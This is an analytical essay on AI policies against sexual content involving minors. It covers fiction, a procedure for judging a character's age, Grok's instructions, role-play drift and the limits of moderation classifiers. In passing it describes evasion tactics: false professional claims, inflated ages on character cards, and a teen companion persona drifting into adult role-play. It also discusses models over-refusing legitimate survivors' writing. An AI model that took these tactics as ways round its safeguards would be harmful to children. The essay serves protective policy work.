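Coming-of-age fiction is harder to judge, because many good novels about teenagers include sex. Anthropic forbids content that sexualizes minors, which suggests that how the content treats the subject matters as well as the subject itself. OpenAI forbids sexual content involving minors, which is a little broader. Under either rule, a model should be able to say that two 17-year-olds slept together and describe how it affected their friendship, but it should not depict the sex. Novelists lose the model's help with that scene, though they can write it themselves.

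Literary criticism raises fewer problems. A student can ask how the narrator of *Lolita* manipulates the reader, and the model can give a useful answer without writing a new scene in the narrator's voice. Asking the model to continue the novel is a different request, even if the student calls it an exercise in style.

Whether information about preventing abuse is acceptable depends on how it will be used. Parents need to know how offenders gain a child's trust, but an offender could learn from the same explanation. Anthropic bans help with grooming and instructions for concealing abuse. The ban plainly covers a script for approaching a particular child, but it doesn't cover a list of warning signs.

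Anthropic's policy gives content "designed to impersonate a minor" as an example of facilitating grooming. A model that applied this phrase mechanically could wrongly refuse to play a frightened child so that new helpline counsellors can practise. That isn't grooming, and a sensible reading of the phrase would exclude it.

A small change of wording in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has benefited survivors of child abuse. An earlier version forbade users to "facilitate or depict child abuse of any form", which, taken literally, ruled out almost any memoir of an abusive childhood, including one about beatings or neglect. The current version keeps "facilitate" and drops "depict". But the policy's section on explicit content still forbids users to depict sex acts and has no stated exception for literature or testimony, so a person who wants help writing about sexual abuse depends on Anthropic and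 its model to apply that section sensibly.

OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly allows factual, non-graphic discussion of sexual abuse. That covers a survivor who wants to talk about what happened, or a teacher preparing a lesson on consent. It may not cover a survivor who has written an honest and graphic chapter and wants it edited.

OpenAI generally lets its model transform sensitive text that a user supplies, reasoning that the user already has the text and a translation adds little risk. It doesn't extend this permission to sexual content involving minors, which creates difficulty for legal and clinical work. A lawyer may need to translate a witness statement, and a therapist may need to summarize notes in which a patient describes abuse in detail. OpenAI's reasoning for the general permission seems to apply to the witness statement too.

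OpenAI restricts this because it has caught users uploading abuse images and asking for detailed descriptions of them. A general permission to transform such material would have allowed those requests, and it would also let a user submit a rough fantasy and ask for a better version. The restriction that stops those users also limits the lawyer and the therapist.

### The errors of absolute and contextual rules

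An absolute rule forbids something regardless of purpose, while a contextual rule depends on the purpose or setting, and the two kinds of rule fail in different ways.

A model under an absolute rule refuses people who have good reasons for their requests, such as the survivor with the graphic chapter. A survivor who has rarely told anyone about the abuse may take the refusal as a judgement on them. If the system also misclassifies the chapter as an attempt to find abusive material, OpenAI's new procedure would remove the conversation and lock the user out for a day. An appeal might restore the account, but the draft could be gone and the user may not try again.

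Users can deceive a model that follows a contextual rule, because the model usually can't check what they claim. OpenAI wants its model to refuse to write political messages aimed at one person even when the user claims to be that person, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A user could just as easily falsely claim to be a therapist. Someone who finds a claim that works can also share it, so one weakness in a contextual rule may produce thousands of bad replies, whereas each mistaken refusal usually affects one person.

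An absolute ban is clearly better for sexual role-play involving childlike characters. Novelists, survivors and clinicians can do their work without such role-play, so the ban wrongly excludes very few people, and an exception would mostly help people who lie about their purpose.

When a request is about child abuse but doesn't seek a sexual scene, it is probably far more likely to be legitimate than dangerous. A model that refuses whenever a message mentions both a child and sex will fail most of the people who ask. It should judge these requests by what it would have to write. It can explain how grooming works, discuss a novel, or help a survivor decide what to include in a chapter without relying on any claim about the user's profession.

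Some professionals need a model to process graphic testimony. A contract with a law firm or hospital is a much better basis for trusting them than a claim typed into a chat, because the developer can check who the customer is and limit what it uses the model for. OpenAI's exceptions for approved partners could support such contracts, and Anthropic already runs similar schemes in other fields. A survivor writing alone has no institution to apply on their behalf, but the developer can at least make sure that the model refuses only the graphic passage, leaves the draft intact and offers to help with the rest.

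## How a model should judge whether a fictional character is a minor

A model can follow a rule against sexual content about minors only if it can tell which characters are minors. The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI don't explain how to do this. A fictional character may have no true age if the author never decided on one. In that case, the model can only judge whether a careful reader would take the character for a child.

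The procedure below and the comparison of rules after it are original analysis, not any company's documented practice.

### A procedure

The model should apply these steps to everyone who takes part in the scene, including the character the user plays.

1. Decide whether the scene is sexual or is heading that way. A child in a family argument or a doctor's waiting room needs no age check. The check should start when a story turns romantic or begins to dwell on someone's body, because the model can't take back a sexual scene it has already written.
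2. Look for a stated age in the character card, the system prompt and the conversation. An age under 18 settles the question. An adult age is evidence but doesn't settle it.
3. If the character comes from a book, film or game, find their age at the point in the plot where the scene takes place. An older version counts as an adult only if the new story gives the character an adult's life and manner as well as a higher number.
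4. Consider the character's stage of life. Attending a primary or secondary school, having a legal guardian or needing a parent's permission for ordinary things all suggest a minor. A career or grown-up children suggest an adult. Living with parents proves very little.
5. Consider appearance, speech and behaviour together. Height, shyness or a fondness for toys should count for little alone, since plenty of adults share them. It matters much more if the character looks like a child, understands the world as a child does, and everyone in the story treats them as one.
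6. If the evidence conflicts, ask what impression the whole would leave on a careful reader, and give most weight to the passages closest to the sexual element. If real doubt remains, leave the sexual element out.
7. Repeat the check at every turn.

Step 2 treats low and high stated ages differently because authors have a reason to lie only about the high ones. On a service that refuses sexual scenes with minors, an author gains nothing by calling an adult character 15, but one who knows the rule can gain by calling a child 18. Suppose 90 percent of cards for plainly adult characters give an adult age, and 5 percent of cards for childlike characters do. An adult age is then 18 times as common among the adult characters, which makes it excellent evidence. Once authors learn that an adult age is all they need, the 5 percent might rise to 80, and a stated adult age would be almost no evidence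 that a character is an adult.

How much doubt should stop a scene depends on how much worse it is to write a sexual scene about a minor than to refuse one about an adult. Suppose it is *k* times as bad, and let *p* be the probability that a careful reader would see the character as a minor. Writing the scene then has an expected harm of *pk* and declining has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so declining is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). That threshold is about 5 percent if *k* is 20, and about 2 percent if *k* is 50.

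Thresholds this low can make a model refuse too often. If one sexual scene in a hundred involves a minor, a cue that is three times as common among child characters as among adults raises *p* from 1 percent to about 3 percent. A model with *k* at 50 would refuse on that cue alone, and could end up refusing every character described as short. It should usually read the rest of the card before deciding, because the card may mention a divorce or a primary school, and either would change *p* a lot.

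The model can also ask the characters' ages if the user gives no indication of them, as in a story about two strangers on a train. If a character already seems like a child, asking makes it easy for the user to supply an adult age, so the model should decline instead.

Step 7 matters because the fact that settles a character's age can come up late. In an office romance, both characters might seem to be adults until, forty messages in, one mentions being there on work experience from school. Neither the user nor the model necessarily did anything wrong up to that point, but the romance has to stop. A later claim that the character is an adult deserves more suspicion. If the user now says that the character is 19, but the character still goes back to the same school on Monday, the stated age does little to show that the character is an adult.

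### Three simpler rules

A company could replace most of this with a single rule. It could let the stated age decide, let any childlike cue decide, or let the overall impression decide. The choice matters for characters like these:

- Priya, 34, works in an office. She is under five feet tall, strangers take her for a student, and she keeps soft toys on her desk. She also manages a team of six and is arguing with her bank about a mortgage.
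- Oren, a spirit in a fantasy story, is supposedly 900 years old. He looks about nine, doesn't understand money, and cries when his guardian leaves the room.
- Martin, 41, plays a schoolboy in a village pantomime. He puts on a child's voice for the part, complains about his knees between scenes, and drives the rest of the cast home.

| Rule | Priya | Oren | Martin | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
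| Stated age decides | Adult | Adult | Adult | Accepts a child with an adult age attached |
| Any childlike cue decides | Minor | Minor | Minor | Rejects adults who share a trait with children |
| Overall impression decides | Adult | Minor | Adult, while the pretence is obvious | Gives inconsistent answers in close cases |

The stated-age rule is easy to apply and predictable, but it wrongly treats Oren as an adult, since he is a child in every respect except his stated age. The rule also often can't be applied, because most Character.AI cards give no age.

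Letting any single cue decide gives the right answer for Oren but the wrong one for Priya. That mistake inconveniences novelists, but it does more harm to real adults. Some adults are short or have disabilities that affect their speech or growth, and a model that won't let a character like them have a love life is treating them as children.

The overall-impression rule handles all three sensibly, so the procedure above relies on it except where someone states an age under 18. However, the rule is hard to apply consistently. Two reviewers may disagree about a borderline character, the same model may give different answers on different runs, and users can't always predict the result. English juries face similar uncertainty when they decide whether a picture gives the predominant impression of a child. A company can reduce this inconsistency, but not eliminate it, by training its model on worked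 examples.

Martin is the hardest of the three to judge. The pantomime makes his pretence obvious, but a long age-play scene can lose every sign that he is an adult and leave only the childlike speech. The Sydney magistrate in Mastrosa's case convicted over passages like that, despite the character's stated age. Under the impression rule, Martin therefore counts as an adult only while readers can still tell that he is one.

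A company may decide to refuse sexual age play even when the character is an adult pretending to be a child. That would be a policy choice rather than a finding about the character's age. One practical reason to refuse is that the model would have to write a convincing child while keeping it clear that the character is an adult, perhaps for hundreds of messages.

### xAI's instruction about "teenage" and "girl"

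xAI has given its Grok models unusually direct guidance on this subject. It regularly publishes Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The GitHub user pre63, in *Safety Instructions*, posted an unofficial copy of the instructions for Grok 4, last updated in December 2025. In that copy, xAI tells Grok to assume good intent and to avoid worst-case assumptions without evidence. Its first example is that "teenage" or "girl" "does not necessarily imply underage".

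The same instructions forbid child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions". They also say there are no restrictions on dark or violent sexual fiction about adults.

The words "teenage" and "girl" do not by themselves prove that a character is a minor, because 18- and 19-year-olds are teenagers and people often call grown women girls. A model that took either word as proof would refuse many stories about adults. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the general aim as refusing requests that show a clear intent to break the law without over-refusing sensitive ones. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes a safeguard beyond the prompt, a set of separate filters that reject requests for child sexual abuse material before the model answers them.

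But the instruction covers only what Grok should not conclude, not what it should look for. Five of the seven ages from 13 to 19 are under 18. The probability that a "teenage" character is a minor isn't necessarily five in seven, since people who write adult fiction may more often mean 18 or 19, but it is still far above any sensible threshold for writing a sexual scene. The model should look for more evidence when it sees the word. "Girl" is a much weaker cue and often doesn't indicate age at all.

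Intent is also the wrong test here, because a character's age doesn't depend on the user's plans. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) bases the company's basic refusal policy on clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. That makes sense for a question about explosives, where the danger lies in what the user will do next. But someone can sincerely believe they are writing an ordinary romance, without intending any crime, and still have put a 16-year-old in it.

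In Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, says that a company without a hard line faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". She was talking about unpleasant content on Grok generally, but her point also applies to this instruction.

There is no good public evidence of what the instruction did in practice. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit AI Forensics examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1 and found that 2 percent showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. Grok was also editing photographs of real people at the time, so the figure is weak evidence of how it judges invented characters in text.

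The lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon concern images too. In *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Rankin (2026) quotes SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary that makes Grok, which responded that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent "whether real or AI-generated". This principle is clear, but it leaves open how Grok should recognize a minor.

It is unclear whether the instruction still applies. Mintlify's *Grok 4.2*, a third-party summary of a later prompt, doesn't list it. According to the summary, Grok should interpret ambiguous queries non-sexually, and should decline if it becomes "explicitly clear" that the user wants sexual content about a minor. The first rule is an improvement, since an innocent question about a teenager should get an innocent answer. The second requires too much certainty, because it could miss most characters who are only implied to be minors.

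The missing line may still be in the prompt, because a summary can leave things out. xAI's published prompts have also been incomplete. Software developer Simon Willison noticed that a passage blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025 did not appear in the published history, and he criticized xAI for updating the public copies by hand.

xAI could fix the instruction without making it much longer. It could say that neither word settles a character's age, and that Grok must find other evidence of adulthood before it writes a sexual scene.

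### What the research shows about long role-play

No published benchmark seems to test whether models can tell that a fictional character is a minor. Researchers have tried to estimate real authors' ages from their writing, but that is a different problem because a 40-year-old novelist can write a convincing child character. Studies of related skills give some reason for concern.

*TimeChara* (Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can play a character from a novel at a particular point in the story. Even GPT-4o, then one of the best models, often got this wrong, for instance by giving characters knowledge of events that had not happened to them yet. Models could make the same mistake with age. If a character is 11 in the first book of a series and a parent in the last, a model could give the child the adult's age.

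*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that models performed an average of 39 percent worse across six kinds of task when they received the details over several messages instead of all at once. The models tended to make assumptions early and then rely on them too heavily. The tasks were not role-play, but the details of the office romance above also arrive over several messages. A model that assumed from the first message that everyone was an adult may give too little weight to the school when it comes up.

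Models can also drift from their instructions. In a 2024 study of chatbots talking to each other, Li and colleagues found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did so significantly within eight rounds. Those models are now very old. Current models handle long texts far better, but nobody appears to have published how much better they keep track of a character's age.

A persona's limits can weaken as a conversation goes on, and this still happened in a product people were using in 2026. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* describes long conversations in which Good Rudi, a Grok companion meant for teenagers, began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and gave access to erotic role-play that should have been limited to adults. This failure concerned the user's age rather than the character's.

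Commercial incentives may discourage a model from checking a character's age. The check can interrupt a story the user is enjoying, and McGlynn and colleagues argue that training for users' approval pushes the model to keep going.

Operators could have their software keep a short record of each character's age and the evidence for it, and add that record to the text the model receives at every turn, rather than rely on the model's memory. The record should include changes. If a character was 16 in the tenth message and 19 in the twelfth, the model should receive both ages, even after the software has dropped the original messages.

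### Personas, languages, pictures and voices

An operator can set a persona's age and manner before the user types anything. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the prompts for several of its characters, including Ani. A model should treat an adult age in an operator's prompt as it would treat one on a user's character card. The operator may be more trustworthy than an anonymous author, but a professional-looking prompt can still describe a child.

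Models that follow instructions well may be especially vulnerable to a bad persona. In an automated audit by xAI, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse 16 percent of the time when the system prompt encouraged it, and Grok 4.20 did so 32 percent of the time. xAI attributes the increase to the newer model's improved ability to follow system prompts. The audit covered misuse in general, with no separate result for child safety.

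The same document reports a violation rate that rounds to zero on several thousand harmful requests. But each request was a single message, while a companion app's persona and the user's story build up over many messages.

Translation causes subtler errors. A college student is usually an adult in the United States but may be 16 in Britain. Under the traditional Korean way of counting, a baby is one at birth and gains a year every New Year's Day, so a character described as 18 could be 16 by international reckoning. Words for young women also cover different age ranges in different languages. A model should work out what a school year or form of address means in the story's setting before inferring an age from it.

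The age of a drawn character is hard to judge by appearance because many styles give adults large eyes, small noses and smooth faces. The most useful comparison is with other characters in the same style. If the artist gives teachers and parents adult proportions but not this character, that suggests the character is a minor. If everyone looks young, the picture is much weaker evidence, and the model should rely more on the story.

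An app can show the user a portrait or an animated avatar while sending only text to the language model that writes the replies. A character who seems adult in the text could then appear on the screen as a child, and the model could not detect it. The operator should check the avatar before publishing it and give the model an accurate description of it. If the app generates new pictures during the chat, it has to check those too.

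A high voice is weak evidence that a character is a minor, since some adults have one and adult actors often play children. What the character says, and how well they seem to understand it, is usually more informative. But a voice chosen to sound like a small child should count against a stated adult age, particularly if the author picked it over other voices the operator offered. A system that converts speech to text before checking it will lose this evidence.

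### What the model should do

If a character seems to be a minor, the model should decline the sexual element and, in most cases, offer to continue the rest of the story. In the office romance, it could step out of character, say briefly that it won't write romance involving someone still at school, and return to the plot about the failing company. It doesn't need to lecture the user, who may not have noticed the problem.

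The model should not skip ahead to the next morning if the story still implies that the sexual scene took place. It should also not quietly change the character's age to 19 and continue, because everything else about the character would stay the same.

A model that looks at the whole character can be honest about why it judged that character to be a minor. Giving the reason would teach users what to change if the model accepted a new age without question. An honest explanation is much more useful to someone whose adult character the model has misjudged, because they can point to evidence already in the story, such as a job or a marriage to another adult. The model should be willing to admit a mistake.

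Sometimes the model itself introduces the problem, perhaps by giving an adult character a childlike manner that nobody asked for. It should then say the mistake was its own, drop the detail and stop the sexual scene. It shouldn't resume the scene a few messages later as if nothing had happened, because the earlier text will still influence its replies.

The model should refuse a persona altogether if it exists mainly to present a child sexually. Such a persona has no separate story to continue, and a milder version would keep the same character in place and encourage the user to try again. The model should also end the conversation if a user keeps returning to the sexual element after a clear refusal, or keeps changing a character's age to get around a refusal.

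If a user mentions sexual interest in a real child, the model should stop the role-play and direct them to confidential help, such as the Stop It Now helpline. If the user describes a child in immediate danger, or asks for help getting access to a child, the operator should have a person urgently review the conversation and decide whether to contact the authorities.

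## How classifiers detect violations

Operators enforce their role-play rules mainly with classifiers, because no staff could read every conversation. A classifier scores a piece of content, and the operator decides what happens at each score. Violations are rare on most services, so even an accurate classifier can flag far more innocent conversations than real violations. Developers have published very little about how well their classifiers recognize a fictional minor.

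### From the character card to the account

In the office romance described earlier, one character turns out after forty messages to be a school student on work experience. The operator can check the character card, each user message, each reply and the conversation as a whole.

The card check happens when an author publishes the character. It takes little compute because one check covers every later conversation, but it can only enforce the operator's own rule. The Romanian app AICHIKI requires characters to be presented as 16 or older, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). A check based on that rule would accept a 16-year-old character, whom Anthropic and OpenAI count as a minor. The office romance would pass under either rule, since nothing on its card suggests a school pupil.

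OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a service that scores the user's message and the model's reply in one request. The model writes its reply regardless of the scores, so the operator has to hold the reply back until the scores arrive. If an app displays text as the model writes it, the user may have read the whole reply by then.

In the office romance example, the message about school is innocent, and the next romantic reply may not mention school. A check on the whole conversation can connect the two. OpenAI combines prompt checks with context-aware classifiers and abuse monitoring.

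OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block, partly because a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. Operators can sensibly set a different threshold for each consequence. Stopping one scene by mistake does the user little harm, so a fairly low score can justify it. Suspending an account needs much better evidence, and a report to the authorities should normally wait until a person has read the conversation.

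At OpenAI, trained staff review a conversation only after a classifier flags it. Small companies have fewer options. AICHIKI's developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he and his wife read the flagged content themselves.

If the violation is real, the operator can act against the account. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends that developers attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt the whole app. Anthropic (2026) banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of every kind between January and June 2026. In the previous six months, it received about 52,000 appeals and reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3 percent of the appeals. The low reversal rate doesn't prove the other bans were correct, and people wrongly banned over something this embarrassing may be especially reluctant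 to appeal.

### How published systems define the category

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines the category for sexual content involving minors in OpenAI's free moderation model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out the categories for Llama Guard 4, a classifier that anyone can download. The industry group MLCommons wrote a list of hazards for its safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025). Thorn, an American child protection organization, makes a text classifier that platforms can buy through Hive, whose *CSE Text Classifier API* documentation describes the classifier's labels.

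Some newer models apply a policy that the operator writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents one such model, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026) tests another, Shieldstral.

| System | What it covers | Fiction | Implied minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation model | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Not mentioned, but the wording covers it | Not mentioned |
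| Llama Guard 4 | Child nudity, and content that depicts, enables, encourages or excuses child sexual abuse | Not mentioned, but "depicts" covers it | Not mentioned |
| AILuminate | Responses that contain, describe, enable, encourage or endorse the sexual abuse of people under 18 | Probably covered, despite a general allowance for stories | Not mentioned |
| Thorn's text classifier | Several labels, including discussion of child sexual abuse and references to a minor | Covers text fantasizing about abuse | The label for minors requires an unambiguous reference |
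| gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral | Whatever the operator's policy describes | The operator decides | The operator decides |

AILuminate's allowance for fiction probably doesn't apply to its child exploitation category. Its guidance lets characters in a story say things that a chatbot couldn't say on its own behalf, such as one bank robber encouraging another, and it allows responses to describe most crimes. But under the child exploitation category, describing the abuse is itself a violation. KORA, a 2026 benchmark for the safety of children who use AI, explicitly covers sexual abuse "regardless of fictional framing".

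Characters who are only implied to be minors are a bigger gap in detection. AILuminate's guidance notes that human reviewers tend to treat truly ambiguous content as benign, although they should refer borderline cases for further review. AILuminate also counts a response as unsafe if it violates any category, and erotic chat is a separate category. Reviewers could therefore correctly reject a scene because it is erotic without noticing that a character is a minor. A service that offers adult erotica may exclude the erotic chat category, and would then have to recognize the minor to reject the scene.

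A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, while gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy along with the content and returns a decision with its reasoning. An operator using it can therefore fix many classification errors by writing a better definition. The policy could define an implied minor, explain how to treat a childlike character with a stated adult age, and include worked examples. The operator could then revise the policy without retraining the model.

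Llama Guard 4 also lets users rewrite its categories, and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* replaced them with a policy for the social network Bluesky. The researchers called Shieldstral ten times per post, once for each type of harm, and kept only the highest-scoring label. Keeping one label would be a poor fit for role-play, where the combination of a sexual scene and a minor is what matters.

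Models that read a written policy are slower and cost more to run than trained classifiers. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its policy-reading model.

### Published results

In September 2024, OpenAI tested its moderation model on text from public data. The model scored 0.872 for sexual content involving minors and 0.950 for sexual content in general. These scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarize a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1. The 0.872 score doesn't show how many violations the model would miss at a particular threshold, and it would usually be lower on traffic with a smaller share of violations than the test set.

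Meta released its Llama Guard 4 classifier in April 2025. In Meta's in-house test of English model replies, the classifier caught 69 percent of violating replies and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones, according to results republished by NVIDIA. These figures cover all its hazard categories together, so its results for child exploitation alone could be much better or worse.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. The larger model scored 82.9 percent on a 2022 moderation dataset and 79.3 percent on ToxicChat, a set of users' messages to an open-source chatbot. In a harder internal test that applied several policies at once, it classified 46.3 percent of the texts correctly under all of them.

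None of those results is specific to minors. The report lists a score of 0.945 for sexual content involving minors, but that score measures how often the model avoided writing unsafe replies as a chatbot, not how well it classifies other people's text.

Hive gives no precision or recall figures for Thorn's text classifier. No published test seems to measure any of these systems on long fictional role-play with childlike characters, so operators have to test a classifier on their own service before relying on it.

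### Rare violations and false alarms

Suppose a service has one million conversations, of which 100 are violations. Its classifier has a recall of 95 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of innocent conversations. It correctly flags 95 violations and wrongly flags about 5,000 of the other 999,900 conversations. Its precision is therefore 95 divided by roughly 5,095, or about 1.9 percent, which means that more than 98 percent of the flagged conversations are innocent.

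A second stage can review only the flagged conversations. If it keeps the flag on 95 percent of the real violations and 2 percent of the innocent conversations, most of the false alarms disappear, as the table shows. The last row shows the results for a worse second stage, which keeps the flag on 20 percent of the innocent conversations.

| Stages | Violations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Precision |
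|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Second stage wrongly keeps 2% | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |
| Second stage wrongly keeps 20% | About 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |

At five minutes per conversation, staff would need about 425 hours to read everything the first classifier flagged, but only 16 hours to read what remained after the better second stage. However, adding that stage increases the number of missed violations from five to about ten.

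The case in the last row could well happen because the two stages may make the same mistakes. If both tend to mistake short adult characters for children, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. The second stage should therefore work differently, for example by using the full conversation and a detailed written policy.

For biology and self-harm, OpenAI already uses a small, fast classifier to select content that a slower reasoning model then reviews. The classifier needs high recall because the reasoning model never receives content that the classifier misses. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used up to 16 percent of total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning.

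Precision also depends on how common violations are. If 5 percent of the million conversations were violations, close to the share of scenarios in UpGuard's leaked data, the original classifier would flag 47,500 of the 50,000 violations and only 4,750 innocent conversations, a precision of 91 percent without any second stage. A classifier that seems nearly useless on a general chatbot could therefore work well on a site full of sexualized child characters.

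At Llama Guard 4's published English rates, the classifier would catch 69 of the original 100 violations in a million and wrongly flag about 110,000 others. This is only an illustration, because Meta measured those rates on single replies across many hazards, but nobody should ban users based on such a flag alone.

Thorn's *Today the internet is safer* reports that its text tool processed more than three million lines in its first year and identified almost 3,200 as potential child exploitation. Even if every flag was wrong, the tool flagged only about 0.1 percent of the innocent lines in this real traffic. Thorn doesn't say how many violations the tool missed, so the low rate may have come with low recall.

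If a classifier checked each message separately with a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, and its errors were independent, a 200-message conversation would have an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, which lowers that figure, but operators still shouldn't treat a per-message error rate as the rate for whole conversations.

### Why the errors arise

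Good training examples are scarce because violations make up a tiny share of ordinary traffic, so a random sample of messages would contain few or none. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's moderation system used active learning to find rare cases. The current model helps select which messages people label next, usually those that are hard for it to classify.

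Developers can also create artificial examples, but the law limits this for images. OpenAI points out that American law bars companies from creating or possessing CSAM, even to test their safeguards, and its *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to legally protect good-faith prevention work. Written examples are easier to handle in the United States because they aren't CSAM. In countries that criminalize written fiction of this kind, such as Australia, developers may need to rely on a specific defence.

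Messages about real abuse are an imperfect substitute for fiction as training data. Thorn trained its text models on messages about sextortion, trading abuse material and harming children offline, according to its *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025). That data suits a messaging service, which aims to find real victims. But a role-play scene is mostly narration and dialogue, and a classifier trained on offenders' messages may miss it or mistake fiction for a confession.

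A classifier has to decide whether a scene is sexual and whether a participant is a minor. If it gets each judgement right for 95 percent of violations, and the errors are independent, it will get both right for about 90 percent. Thorn lets platforms combine labels, which helps when both facts appear in the same passage.

Combining labels across a whole conversation creates new false alarms. A story about a married couple may mention their young daughter at breakfast and include a love scene that night. The story contains both a minor and sex, but the child has no part in the sexual scene. To avoid flagging it, the classifier has to link the age to the right character.

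An account of real abuse may also mention both sex and a child. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) audited 174 categories in 17 safety taxonomies and found none for users who disclose that someone else is harming them. They warn that detecting and then suppressing such a disclosure makes the problem worse. Operators should therefore give abuse disclosures a separate label and send the user a supportive reply instead of an accusation.

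Long conversations are also harder to classify because the evidence can be scattered across many messages. Under its standard instructions, Llama Guard 4 judges only the last message, with the earlier ones as context. Thorn's classifier accepts at most 1,024 characters at a time, roughly 180 English words, which is shorter than many role-play replies. With either tool, the operator can include its running record of the characters' ages in the input, if the record fits.

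Performance also varies by language. In the results that NVIDIA reproduces, Llama Guard 4's recall drops from 69 percent in English to 43 percent in other languages. Hive offers Thorn's classifier in English and Spanish. OpenAI reports better accuracy than its previous model across forty languages but doesn't give separate results for minors. *AILuminate* explains that many African and Asian languages lack the digitized text that developers need. People also mix languages within a conversation, which can further reduce accuracy.

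### Pictures and voices

Operators find known abuse images by hash matching, in which software compares a picture's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of confirmed material. This works well for uploads, but the fingerprint of a newly generated picture of an invented child is not on the list, so operators need a classifier to find it.

The category for minors in OpenAI's moderation model doesn't support images. If a developer submits a picture without text, the category returns a score of zero because the model didn't check the picture for it. Llama Guard 4 can assess a picture alongside a written prompt, but Meta doesn't support its use on AI-generated images, the kind companion apps produce. OpenAI tells developers that its moderation model is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection.

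Thorn trains its image classifier on confirmed child sexual abuse material, and says general moderation tools may just combine age recognition with detection of adult pornography. A classifier trained on photographs may still struggle with cartoons, so an app with drawn characters should test it on drawings in the same style.

The company that hosts a model can add its own check. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes an image filter that Google runs on requests to Claude, separately from Anthropic's filters.

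OpenAI's moderation model doesn't classify audio, so an operator that relies on it can check only the transcript of a voice call, which leaves out the evidence in the voice itself.

### Reports to the authorities

US federal law requires online services to report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, once they know about it. Since 2024 they have also had to report apparent child sex trafficking and attempts to entice a minor into sexual activity. The law doesn't require them to search for any of this. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement.

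The duty to report covers images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. It doesn't cover written fiction or offences under section 1466A, the obscenity law that applies to drawings of invented children. A company may still report such material voluntarily.

OpenAI treats text in roughly the same way. When a user seeks sexual stories about minors, it reports them to NCMEC if apparent CSAM is involved, for example if they upload an abuse image as part of a role-play. But OpenAI also says it reports anyone who tries to generate child sexual exploitation material, so it isn't entirely clear whether a text-only story could lead to a report. Under Anthropic's policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*, the company reports CSAM, including AI-generated material, and coercion or enticement of a minor. The policy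 doesn't mention fictional text.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or content, so these figures don't show how many people were involved. They include requests for CSAM as well as uploads. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content between July and December 2025. Neither company publishes how many of its reports arose from role-play.

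Companies have good reason not to report every fictional story, because investigators have limited time and a story about an invented child usually gives them no victim to find. In its proposals to lawmakers, OpenAI calls for reports that are more useful to investigators. A company should still report a conversation that suggests the child is real or that the user has access to a child, and a trained person should make that decision.

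Other countries set their own duties, and Australia's extend to text.

### The privacy objection

Companion app users tell their characters things they wouldn't tell another person, and a classifier that checks every message processes all of it. In the invented example, if people reviewed everything the first classifier flagged, strangers would read about 5,000 innocent conversations to find 95 violations. Many of the innocent conversations would be lawful sexual fantasies between adult characters, and some would be accounts of real abuse.

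Better classifiers reduce this intrusion on privacy but can't remove it. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) explains that services tune their detection of new abuse material for high precision, but it always produces significant numbers of false positives. Services usually have people check the results so that innocent content doesn't reach the authorities. This review protects users from false reports, but it also exposes some of their private writing to the reviewers.

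The privacy objection is strongest against scanning messages between two people, especially when the service encrypts them so that it can't read them. But a company that hosts a chatbot already has to process every word to produce a reply, so an automatic check reveals little more. Most of the added privacy loss comes afterwards, when an employee reads the chat, the company stores it for longer, or the police receive it.

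Automatic checks on hosted role-play are therefore reasonable if the operator limits how it handles flagged conversations. It should run a second check before anyone reads a conversation, show reviewers only the parts they need, and delete flagged material that turns out to be innocent, unless the user needs it for an appeal. It should also tell users about the checks in plain language.

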